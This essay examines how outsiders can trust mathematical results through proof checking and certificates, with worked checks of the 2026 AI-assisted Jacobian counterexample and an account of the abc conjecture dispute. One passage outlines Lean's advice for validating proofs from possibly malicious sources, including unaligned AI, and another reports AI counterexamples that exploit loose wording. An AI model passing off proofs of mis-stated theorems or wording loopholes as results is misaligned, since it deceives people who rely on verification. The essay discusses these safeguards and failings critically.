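# How proofs are checked without trusting the prover, and what this shows about expertise without empirical feedback

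## Judging experts when the world gives no feedback

A mathematical proof is an argument in which each step follows from accepted starting points or from earlier steps. Mathematicians treat proof, rather than observation or experiment, as what establishes a result. Other people, and sometimes a computer program, then check the argument for mistakes, and this check doesn't depend on trusting the author.

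Mathematics is an odd case for the study of expertise. Outsiders usually tell real experts from impostors by watching whether the experts' predictions come true or their repairs work. Pure mathematics offers very little of this empirical feedback, meaning correction that comes from observing the world, so it is harder to know whom to believe. This problem has some urgency because in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

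### The novice's problem

Plato raised the general problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one of two people who both claim expertise but contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none worth relying on, and cannot train as an expert before the decision is due.

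Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to an expert's field and a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can find out. Much of what experts offer in support of their views is esoteric. The novice usually can't judge how well esoteric premises support a conclusion, either. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that might still help.

A novice who can't follow two experts' arguments can still watch them debate. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman treats this sign with caution, since a coached witness can sound quick and well prepared while knowing little.

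Agreement among other experts looks like stronger evidence than it often is. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let H be the disputed claim, X the guru and Y a follower. On learning that X believes H, the novice should multiply the odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

On learning that Y believes it as well, the novice should multiply again by

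P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

For a blind follower, both of those last probabilities are 1, so the odds stay where they were. The same happens if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether H is true or false. Adding a thousand such followers doesn't change the odds either. David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions is false and that the formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. Still, the arithmetic holds for any Y who is equally likely to go along with X whether X is right or wrong, so a novice who counts experts needs some reason to think that their agreement depends on whether X is right.

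Credentials, the next kind of evidence Goldman considers, are another form of agreement. A university certifies trainees once they have mastered what the certifiers take to be the basic facts and methods, so a credential is reassuring only if the certifiers are right. Evidence of bias is easier for an outsider to use. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But evidence of bias doesn't show a novice which experts are competent, and when a whole field shares a bias, the novice has no unbiased expert to compare the others with.

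This leaves the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. He argues that a novice can check an expert's past answers without knowing the subject, because a statement can be esoteric at one time, when only experts can judge it, and exoteric at another, when anyone can. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to. Someone who keeps getting such things right in advance must have knowledge that the rest of us lack. Luck is a poor explanation when there are very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands.

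The track record also supports the other evidence. Once a few people have shown their expertise this way, a novice has grounds for trusting those they train or vouch for. So credentials and agreement are worth something in astronomy because the eclipses that astronomers predict eventually occur. Goldman admits that novices can seldom check the record when they need it. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how an expert witness did in earlier cases.

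### The argument that expertise needs feedback

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein came from rival traditions, one impressed by expert intuition and the other by its failures. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that such intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues and an adequate chance to learn them. Nurses who spot infections in newborns meet both conditions, but people who make long-range political forecasts don't, however confident they feel. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that expertise grows only from experience with immediate, accurate feedback about how things in the world are related.

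A person can acquire a skill without being able to prove it to a stranger, and a novice needs that proof to identify an expert. *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, by C. Thi Nguyen, examines what happens when no empirical feedback can supply it. Nguyen calls a field obvious if it produces results whose success an ordinary adult can see, and subtle if it doesn't. A subtle field may still be connected to an obvious one. Most people can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and everyone can see whether a reactor runs. A subtle field with no such connection is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognize experts. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the most likely examples.

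Goldman's and Nguyen's points combine into an argument:

1. A novice cannot judge an expert's claims directly, because the claims and the reasons for them are esoteric.
2. Agreement, credentials and apparent impartiality count for little until somebody in the field has shown, in a way the novice can see, that they get things right.
3. The way to show this is a track record of claims that were esoteric when the expert made them and became exoteric later.
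4. Claims become exoteric only through empirical feedback: the eclipse comes, the car starts, the bridge stands.
5. So a field that has no empirical feedback, and no link to a field that has it, cannot certify its experts to a novice.

Nguyen's conclusion is milder than this in one respect. People with partial expertise can make good use of others in the same field. They might notice, for instance, that a friend's arguments keep proving better than their own on reflection. Complete novices can't do this, and people who start out with bad judgment will pick bad advisers and grow more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Nguyen also adopts the philosopher Sarah McGrath's point that on an island there can be no public license, meaning a test of expertise that both sides of a dispute would accept.

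### Mathematics as a counterexample

Each step looks reasonable, but mathematics does not seem to fit. Kahneman and Klein report a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by whether their experienced members perform well. His list of good performers includes mathematicians, chess masters, astronomers and livestock judges, while his list of poor performers includes stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Shanteau found that good feedback was one of the things that separated the two groups, so mathematicians presumably get it from somewhere.

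Mathematicians do learn some things by trying them out. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but testing n = 40 shows that it does not always do so, because the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has passed every such test, and most mathematicians are convinced of it for that reason, according to Kenny Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*. Corfield (2001), discussing the mathematician George Pólya, compares the search for conjectures and proofs to the guided trial and error of the natural sciences. Applications also link mathematics to obvious fields in the way Nguyen describes.

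Numerical tests and practical applications don't fully explain how mathematicians certify results. Tests can disprove a general claim but can't prove one, because there are always more numbers to check. Even mathematicians who are sure of Goldbach's conjecture don't count it as a theorem. A standing bridge is good evidence that the calculus behind it works for bridges, but not evidence about a theorem on infinite sets or about which of two number theorists is right about a particular lemma. Nguyen names number theory as a plausible example of a subtle field, and admits being unable to tell a good proof in it from mechanically generated garbage. Most people looking at a page of number theory couldn't tell either, but that doesn't mean they have no way to find out.

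### Proofs that do not rest on the author's word

Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a reader with the relevant expertise will come to believe its conclusion just by considering the steps. It doesn't matter how the author found the steps or whether the author is honest. Easwaran points out that this allows a person to learn from someone they don't trust at all. The reader already believes the premises and sees independently that each step follows, so they never have to take the author's word. *Deductive proofs*, a 2012 blog post, connects transferability with the idea that a deductive proof has a "built-in opponent".

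Easwaran introduced the idea to explain why mathematicians reject a kind of argument that seems perfectly good. One such argument uses the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly checks whether a large number n is prime. If n is composite, at least three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses, meaning that a quick calculation with any one of them proves that n is composite. If we test 15 smaller numbers chosen at random, the chance that a composite n has no witness among them is at most (1/4)¹⁵, which is less than one in a billion. Some very long proofs that mathematicians accept are surely less certain than that. The philosopher Don Fallis concluded that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject such arguments.

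Suppose, though, that the author publishes the 15 numbers. A reader can redo every calculation and still have no reason to be convinced, because up to a quarter of the smaller numbers fail to be witnesses even when n is composite, and a dishonest author could have chosen 15 of those. The argument works only for someone who knows that the choice was random, and the reader has only the author's word for that. Jeffrey Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied that under any suitable definition such arguments do transfer. A reader can certainly draw 15 fresh numbers, but Easwaran answers that the reader then has a different proof from the author's. Easwaran may be right about the word "proof", but for a doubter who only wants to know whether n is prime, making the random choice matters much more than whose proof it is.

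In mathematics, all the evidence is in the written proof. Experimental science has nothing quite like this transferability. Readers of a physics paper must trust that the authors ran the experiment as described, though they can try to repeat it.

In practice, mathematicians rely on testimony more than this suggests. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure, runs to around 10,000 pages across hundreds of publications, and Easwaran notes that no one person has followed it all. Andersen (2021) observed that many mathematicians will use a result without checking the proof if several experts say they have checked it. The argument for this habit is that each further check lowers the chance of a serious error, because experts check in different ways depending on what they know and like. Their checks are therefore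 partly independent, unlike the beliefs of the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

Easwaran defines transferability as a relation between a proof and a competent reader, and Goldman's novice is not a competent reader. A proof can help the novice only if its steps are small enough to follow without expertise.

### What a checker does, line by line

A formal proof is a proof in which every line is either an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Here is one for 1 + 1 = 2. Write s(x) for "the number after x", so that 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(s(0)). Two axioms say how addition works:

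- Axiom A: x + 0 = x
- Axiom B: x + s(y) = s(x + y)

| Line | Statement | Reason given | What the checker does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0) | Axiom B, with s(0) for x and 0 for y | Makes both replacements in Axiom B and compares the result with line 1, symbol by symbol |
| 2 | s(0) + 0 = s(0) | Axiom A, with s(0) for x | Makes the replacement in Axiom A and compares |
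| 3 | s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)) | Line 1, using the equation in line 2 | Finds s(0) + 0 inside line 1, puts s(0) in its place, and compares |

If line 3 had ended in s(s(s(0))), the comparison would have failed and the checker would have rejected the proof. Checking requires no understanding of numbers and no information about who wrote the lines, so a patient child could do it. In Goldman's terms, every step is exoteric even where the theorem is deeply esoteric, and no one has to wait for an event such as an eclipse to confirm it.

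Philosophers since Goldman have mostly advised novices to judge the experts rather than the issue itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls trying to settle the issue oneself "extremely unpromising", which is fair for a dispute about climate models or monetary policy. But with a formal proof, a novice can settle whether the conclusion follows from the axioms without knowing anything about the author.

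Unlike the table, proofs in mathematics journals use ordinary language and skip whatever the intended reader can fill in. On what philosophers call the Standard View, such a proof is correct if somebody could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, think this misses why proofs are valuable. On their account, mathematicians want to understand structures and find good definitions, and a flawed proof can serve those ends better than a correct but pointless one. They may well be right about mathematicians, but an outsider who only wants to know whether a stated theorem holds needs the proof to be correct.

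### Proof assistants and what they leave to trust

Writing out every line by hand would be too tedious for anything much harder than 1 + 1 = 2. A proof assistant is software that gives people a lot of automated help in writing formal proofs and then checks the result. Lean, the one mathematicians use most, has a shared library called Mathlib. It holds definitions and theorems that human reviewers have approved, so a new proof about prime numbers can start from these instead of from s(0).

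A proof assistant's kernel is the part that accepts or rejects each step. In Lean, and in an older system called Rocq, a finished proof is an expression in a small core language. The kernel computes what that expression proves and compares it with the theorem. Everything else, including the programs that search for proofs, is outside the kernel. Rocq's developers call this separation the de Bruijn criterion, which requires the code that everyone must trust to be small and clearly separate from the rest. The type-checking layer of an early Lean kernel had about 6,000 lines, according to *The Lean Theorem Prover (system description)*. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, a search program can be arbitrarily complicated and doesn't have to be trusted, because the kernel checks its output.

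A novice who relies on a proof checker trusts software instead of a mathematician. This is a good exchange because the same kernel checks every proof, so thousands of users have a chance to run into any error in it. Programmers can also write a second checker and compare the results, as they have done for Lean. The novice must still trust the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a check to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the kernel, the hardware and the axioms. One of Lean's axioms, written out in symbols in Carneiro (2025), treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other. If someone adds a false axiom, the kernel will also accept the false conclusions that follow from it.

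The trusted base also includes the formal statement, the theorem as written in Lean's language. The kernel can confirm that a proof proves that statement, but not that the statement means what a human reader takes it to mean. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, therefore distinguishes an honest attempt, which may contain mistakes, from a possibly malicious one. Against serious malice, it recommends writing the theorem statement oneself in a safe environment, building the submitted proof in isolation, and replaying it through the kernel or an independent checker. It reserves these steps for proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI.

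### Certifying a claim and certifying a person

An outsider may want to certify a claim or a person, and a formal proof can certify a claim regardless of who supplies it. In an example from Goldman, someone in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Goldman says that whether the listener should believe it depends on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor the listener knows or a nine-year-old child. But if the child also hands over a proof file, the kernel accepts it, and the formal statement is the proposition the listener heard, then the listener has the same grounds for believing the proposition as if the professor had written the file.

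The child hasn't become an expert. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it, and the child may have copied the file from a parent. A long track record of accepted proofs, on problems that somebody else chose, would be far better evidence of expertise.

Even that record would cover only proving things, which is just part of what mathematicians value in each other. Easwaran repeats a friend's description of the logician Boris Zilber as "everywhere locally wrong but globally right". Zilber had made a series of conjectures that each turned out to be false but led people to exactly the right sort of mathematics. No kernel could have certified those conjectures, and anyone who ignored Zilber for that reason would have missed the mathematics they led to.

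## The Jacobian conjecture: a refutation anyone can check

Some mathematical claims can be checked without a proof assistant. In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 among the prime numbers. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876, by an indirect test, that it isn't prime, but couldn't name a number that divides it. Frank Cole found the factors in 1903:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

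To check this, a reader can start with 1, double it 67 times, subtract 1, and compare the result with the product of Cole's two factors. Finding the factors was much harder, and is said to have taken Cole three years of Sundays. Every factor of this number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 134, which narrows the search, but someone trying such numbers in order would reach Cole's smaller factor only on attempt 1,445,580.

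Cole's two factors are a certificate, meaning evidence that confirms a claim and takes far less work to check than to find. In July 2026, a certificate not much longer than Cole's refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939.

### The conjecture

A polynomial map takes in a few numbers and gives back just as many, using only addition and multiplication. One such map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). The map that turns (x, y) into (x, y − x²) undoes it, so the first map has a polynomial inverse. The map from (x, y) to (x, y²) has no inverse, because it sends (0, 1) and (0, −1) to the same point.

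The Jacobian determinant is calculated from a map's derivatives and measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. For the map (x, y + x²), it is 1 everywhere. For (x, y²), it is 2y, which is zero along the line y = 0, where the map folds the plane over. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never folds or crushes space around any point.

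Every polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the converse holds, and the Jacobian conjecture is that it does. There was some evidence for it. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recalls that Wang had proved it for polynomials of degree at most 2, and that Moh had verified the two-variable case up to degree 100. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both famous mathematicians, claimed full proofs, so anyone who relied on their reputations would have believed the conjecture, which is false. According to Monash Lens, their proofs contained subtle errors.

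### Checking the counterexample

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on X. Alpöge credited the AI model Claude Fable 5 with work leading to it, and the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

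To refute the conjecture, the map must have a constant non-zero determinant and no polynomial inverse.

The determinant takes more work. It needs nine derivatives, one for each output and each input. The rule is to treat the other letters as constants and replace xⁿ with n times xⁿ⁻¹. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, write out all nine. If t stands for xy and u for 1 + xy, they simplify to:

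| | Derivative in x | Derivative in y | Derivative in z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | 3yu²z + y³(7 + 6t) | 3xu²z + y(8 + 21t + 12t²) | u³ |
| f₂ | 3u(1 + 3t)z + 6y²(2 + 3t) | 6x²uz + 1 + 24t + 27t² | 3xu² |
| f₃ | 2 − 6t − 3x²z | −3x² | −x³ |

For each entry in the last column, cross out its row and column. Four entries remain. Multiply the top left one by the bottom right one, subtract the product of the other two, and multiply the result by the entry itself. The determinant is the first of these three products, minus the second, plus the third. Sorted by powers of z, the contributions are:

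| Part of the determinant | From u³ | From 3xu² | From −x³ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiples of x⁴u⁴z² | 18 | −27 | 9 | 0 |
| Multiples of x²u²z | −18 + 42t + 150t² + 90t³ | 18 − 63t − 225t² − 135t³ | 21t + 75t² + 45t³ | 0 |
| Terms without z | −2 − 48t − 78t² + 142t³ + 444t⁴ + 378t⁵ + 108t⁶ | 48t + 78t² − 231t³ − 666t⁴ − 567t⁵ − 162t⁶ | 89t³ + 222t⁴ + 189t⁵ + 54t⁶ | −2 |

Every term except −2 cancels, so the determinant is −2 at every point. A reader who suspects a mistake can put numbers into the first table. With x = y = 1 and z = 0, its rows become (13, 41, 8), (30, 52, 12) and (−4, −3, −1), and the determinant is again −2. Testing many random points would also give strong evidence, but the algebra covers every point.

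The other half of the check needs only fractions. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), almost every term is zero, and the outputs are (−1/4, 0, 0). At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then:

- f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

So two different points have the same image. An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both of them, which no function can do. Alpöge's post gave a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), with the same image.

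Many people learn to differentiate polynomials at the end of secondary school, and three-by-three determinants usually come in the first year of university. Checking the refutation doesn't require algebraic geometry, the field the conjecture belongs to. Goldman's novice has no time to become an expert, but could learn the rules for derivatives and determinants in a few weeks. Using a computer algebra program would be faster, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* supplies a short piece of code for this.

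We can also rule out a polynomial inverse without finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, credits a former student, Stefan Maubach, with the remark that led to this argument. The third output, f₃, factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If the map had a polynomial inverse, we could rewrite x, y and z as polynomials in the three outputs, which would make the single variable f₃ a product of two non-constant polynomials. A single variable can't be factored that way, so the map has no polynomial inverse.

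Mathematicians also checked the result with proof assistants. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that somebody had already checked it in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos and colleagues checked it in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Their formal proof covers the determinant, the three points and the step from the collision to the missing inverse. It also extends the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-variable conjecture remains open.

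### Why checking is cheaper than finding

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) says that the map is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The map's highest degree is seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have had terms up to degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, the coefficients of all 1,329 possible nonconstant terms must be zero. A general map of this degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of its three polynomials.

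The cancellation looks less miraculous in hindsight. Gao breaks the map into five simple steps, whose determinants multiply. With γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z, the determinants are x³, 1, γ, 2γ² and 1/(γx)³, and their product is 2. This works wherever γx isn't zero, and a polynomial that equals 2 at all those points equals 2 everywhere. The steps produce the outputs in reverse order, and restoring the order changes the determinant to −2. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, reached essentially the same map with elementary algebra by making the simplest choice at each stage, though he already knew Alpöge's map when he chose where to start.

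In computer science, a type of yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check. This means that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, "Does this number have a factor between 2 and one million?" is in NP because the factor itself is the certificate. The definition puts no limit on how long it takes to find a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP can also be solved quickly, and most computer scientists have long expected the answer to be no.

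The definition of NP guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. A timetable proves that a school can schedule its exams in ten sessions without clashes, but if no such timetable exists, there may be no comparably short proof of that. Some negative claims do have short proofs, though as far as anyone knows they are exceptions. For example, a prime number has no factors other than 1 and itself, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short proof that it is prime.

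The Jacobian conjecture fits this definition only loosely, because it is a single question about infinitely many maps, and nobody could have said in advance how large the smallest counterexample would be. But it has the same asymmetry, since one map was enough to refute it, whereas proving it, like proving Goldbach's conjecture, would have taken a general argument, which can be too long for any person to check.

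*GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) gives this asymmetry as a reason to use AI to look for disproofs. Not every counterexample is as easy to check as Alpöge's, though. Sra mentions a claimed disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture that is reportedly invalid because the AI system used a kind of group the conjecture excludes. Only someone who understood the conjecture's conditions would have noticed. Anyone can see that the outputs of Alpöge's map are polynomials, and the only other condition is the one on the determinant.

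### What the novice learns about the prover

The novice does have to rely on other people to know what the conjecture is. The risk is small, because mathematicians had published it many times, long before anyone claimed to have a counterexample. To include a disproof in a public collection, Sra requires that the refuted statement appeared before the search began and that its original conditions are intact.

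The wording of less familiar conjectures can be a problem. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT models 200 conjectures sampled at random from recent mathematics papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, of which 84% passed a review by another instance of the same model, but no experts checked them. Some of the counterexamples were objects that whoever posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude, such as a network with a single point. A counterexample like that can pass every check and still be weak evidence of its finder's skill.

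Alpöge's map is good evidence of skill, since it doesn't rely on a trick of wording and mathematicians had looked for a proof or a counterexample for 87 years. But the map doesn't show whether it came from insight or an enormous search, or how much of the work the model did. Alpöge later said that the mathematicians Alexander Borisov, Ofer Gabber and Adrian Vasiu should get credit for earlier work to the extent that it came close to the result.

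The check also does not show why such a map exists. Mathew told Roytburg that one can check that the result is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes the counterexample as a verified result that people then had to work to understand. According to Gao, Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples just a day after the announcement, and Speyer explained the geometry behind them three days later.

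A single success is also a poor guide to how often a prover succeeds, because failed attempts seldom become public. Benchmarks also count the failures. In *OEIS Open* (2026), Claude Fable 5 proved or disproved 44 of 100 conjectures about integer sequences, on a budget of up to $200 each. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the same model resolved none of 68 conjectures, on a budget of $300 and 72 hours each.

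## The abc conjecture: a proof on which experts could not agree

Mathematicians took about a day to agree that the Jacobian conjecture is false, but after fourteen years they still disagree about whether Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University has proved the abc conjecture. His proof and the main objections to it are public. Both sides include leading experts, and each thinks the other has made an elementary mistake.

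### The conjecture

David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé posed the conjecture in 1985. It is about sums a + b = c in which a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common prime factor. Multiplying the primes that divide the three numbers, using each prime only once, gives a number called the radical. The radical is usually much larger than c. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (Aberdein, 2022) gives the example 15 + 28 = 43, whose radical is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 43 = 9,030.

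The sum 3 + 125 = 128 is unusual. Since 125 = 5³ and 128 = 2⁷, its radical is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Mathematicians measure how unusual a sum is by its quality:

quality = ln c / ln(radical)

The quality of a sum a + b = c is the power to which we must raise the radical to get c. For 3 + 125 = 128, it is ln 128 / ln 30 ≈ 1.43, compared with 0.41 for 15 + 28 = 43. Éric Reyssat found the sum 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵, which has a quality of about 1.63.

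According to the abc conjecture, for any number above 1, however close to 1, only finitely many sums have a higher quality. This isn't true for 1 itself. In the sum 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ, the middle number is always divisible by 8, and the radical counts only one of those three 2s. So the radical is at most three quarters of 9ⁿ, and the quality is above 1 for every n.

A proof would have many consequences. For example, proving a sharper version, in which the quality is always below 2, would prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. If xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for whole numbers with no common factor, the radical is at most xyz, which is less than z³. Since the quality is below 2, zⁿ is less than z⁶, so n is at most 5. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem for exponents 3, 4 and 5 by 1825.

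The abc conjecture allows finitely many exceptions, so no single sum can refute it, whereas a single map was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture. No list of examples can prove it either. Anyone who claims to have settled it must therefore offer a general argument, which other people then have to read.

### From the papers to the impasse

Mochizuki posted the proof in August 2012, in four papers totaling about 500 pages. They set out a theory he had developed, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), and rely on an even larger body of earlier work. Mochizuki had already proved major results, so other mathematicians took the papers seriously, but very few could follow them. That November, O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that something counts as a proof only if it convinces other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job.

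In December 2015, many specialists spent a week trying to understand the theory at a workshop in Oxford, without a breakthrough. Brian Conrad, who attended, published an account of the week and then received unsolicited emails from three people who had independently found a gap in the proof. All three pointed to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Unlike the followers of Goldman's guru, who would agree with anything, these three had formed their views separately, and they are unlikely to have picked the same spot in 500 pages unless something there was hard to justify.

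According to Aberdein, most of the pages before Corollary 3.12 introduce new concepts, and the corollary connects them to more familiar mathematics. The fourth paper derives the abc conjecture from the corollary. In December 2017, after a Japanese newspaper reported that a journal was about to accept the papers, Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn said publicly that the corollary's proof had a gap. Scholze won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in 2018.

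In March 2018 Scholze and a colleague, Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that "there is no proof" and that small changes would not rescue the strategy.

### The disputed step

Mochizuki's argument turns each sum into a geometric object called an elliptic curve. Let Q be a quantity that grows with the size of c, and let R be one that depends on the primes involved. Going by Scholze and Stix's account, and leaving out the error terms, Corollary 3.12 amounts to

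−Q ≤ the average of (jR − j²Q) over j = 1, 2, …, m.

If m = 3, the average of j is 2 and the average of j² is 14/3, so −Q ≤ 2R − 14Q/3, which rearranges to Q ≤ 6R/11. The primes then limit how large c can be, which is the kind of bound required to prove the conjecture. The real argument uses much larger values of m to make the bound sharp enough.

Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning supports only the inequality without the factor j². For m = 3 this is −Q ≤ 2R − Q, or 0 ≤ 2R, which is true of every sum and so puts no limit on Q.

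Scholze and Stix's reasoning concerns the many copies of the same mathematical objects, including the real numbers, in Mochizuki's theory. They treat identical copies as one, then follow the real numbers around a loop of these copies. This is like changing euros into yen, yen into dollars and dollars back into euros. If the rates are consistent, we should end up with the amount we started with. They say that Mochizuki needs an extra factor of j² in one of the exchanges, which would make the rates inconsistent.

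Scholze and Stix admit that their simplifications might seem to remove everything interesting. They reply that Mochizuki accepted some of the simplifications and couldn't explain, in a week of discussion, why the others weren't allowed. They are also certain that the problem would remain if they put the details back.

Mochizuki (2018), in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, replied that this loop never occurs in the proof, and that Scholze and Stix had found a contradiction in a modified theory of their own. On this account, the copies must stay separate because the link between them preserves multiplication but not addition. Squaring is a simple example. The square of 2 × 3 is 2² × 3², but the square of 2 + 3 is 25, while 2² + 3² is 13. If someone links two copies of the whole numbers by squaring and then treats them as the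 same copy, the resulting contradiction comes from treating them as the same, not from squaring.

Mochizuki says that the proof instead places objects from both copies in a common container, with some blurring, and compares their sizes there. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified picture of what this achieves. Raising a number to the power N multiplies its logarithm h by N. If the comparison shows that h and Nh are equal up to a small error E, then Nh ≤ h + E, so h ≤ E/(N − 1), and h can't be large. A bound therefore follows easily if the comparison is legitimate, but the two sides disagree about whether it is.

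Mochizuki is right that a contradiction in a simplified theory needn't be a contradiction in the original. Scholze and Stix's report also never discusses the container, which Mochizuki calls the centerpiece of the argument. But he also faults them for not proving their negative claims rigorously. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, the mathematical physicist and blogger Peter Woit quotes Mochizuki's complaint that the only justification critics give for merging the copies is "I don't see why not".

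This asks too much of the critics. Aberdein, following Don Fallis, distinguishes steps that an author leaves out on purpose, which are usually harmless, from inferential gaps, where the conclusion doesn't follow in the way the author had in mind. To reject a proof, a reader only needs to find a step that nobody can justify. In 2020 Scholze alone made the stronger claim that nothing like Mochizuki's approach can work. That claim does need an argument about the theory as Mochizuki wrote it, and Scholze based his on one of Mochizuki's own theorems.

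### Publication and the state of the dispute in 2026

The papers appeared in March 2021 in *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, the journal of Mochizuki's institute. Mochizuki was the journal's editor-in-chief, but the editorial board had set up a special committee that excluded him. Aberdein found the proof of Corollary 3.12 broadly unchanged. Woit wrote in *Latest on abc* that it was unheard of for a major journal to publish such a proof while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed.

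The two main journals that review published mathematics didn't settle the matter. Scholze reviewed the papers for *zbMath* and wrote that the argument for the corollary "is not a proof". *Mathematical Reviews* chose Mohamed Saïdi, an ally of Mochizuki, who didn't mention Scholze's objection in his review. In 2017 the number theorist Frank Calegari had foreseen a situation where "ABC is a theorem in Kyoto but a conjecture everywhere else".

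In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Kirti Joshi argues that every mathematical assertion in Scholze and Stix's report is wrong, but that Mochizuki's theory had a central problem and that Joshi's own work fixes it. Mochizuki and Scholze have both rejected Joshi's argument.

The most serious attempt to settle the question is Project LANA, which aims to verify IUT in the proof assistant Lean. ZEN University in Japan announced the project in March 2026, after about a year and a half of full-scale work in private. Two of the project's members, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had led the team that checked a difficult theorem of Scholze's in Lean. Another member, Hoshi, had the job of explaining IUT to the others.

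The ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) collects statements in which Topaz describes a specific point that the team kept reaching and couldn't get past, and Hoshi says that many members still see an "insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. In July the project reported that the papers don't clearly explain why two calculations of one quantity, roughly the −Q in the inequality above, must agree. The project is suspending judgment on whether this is a real gap or a failure by its members to understand, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026).

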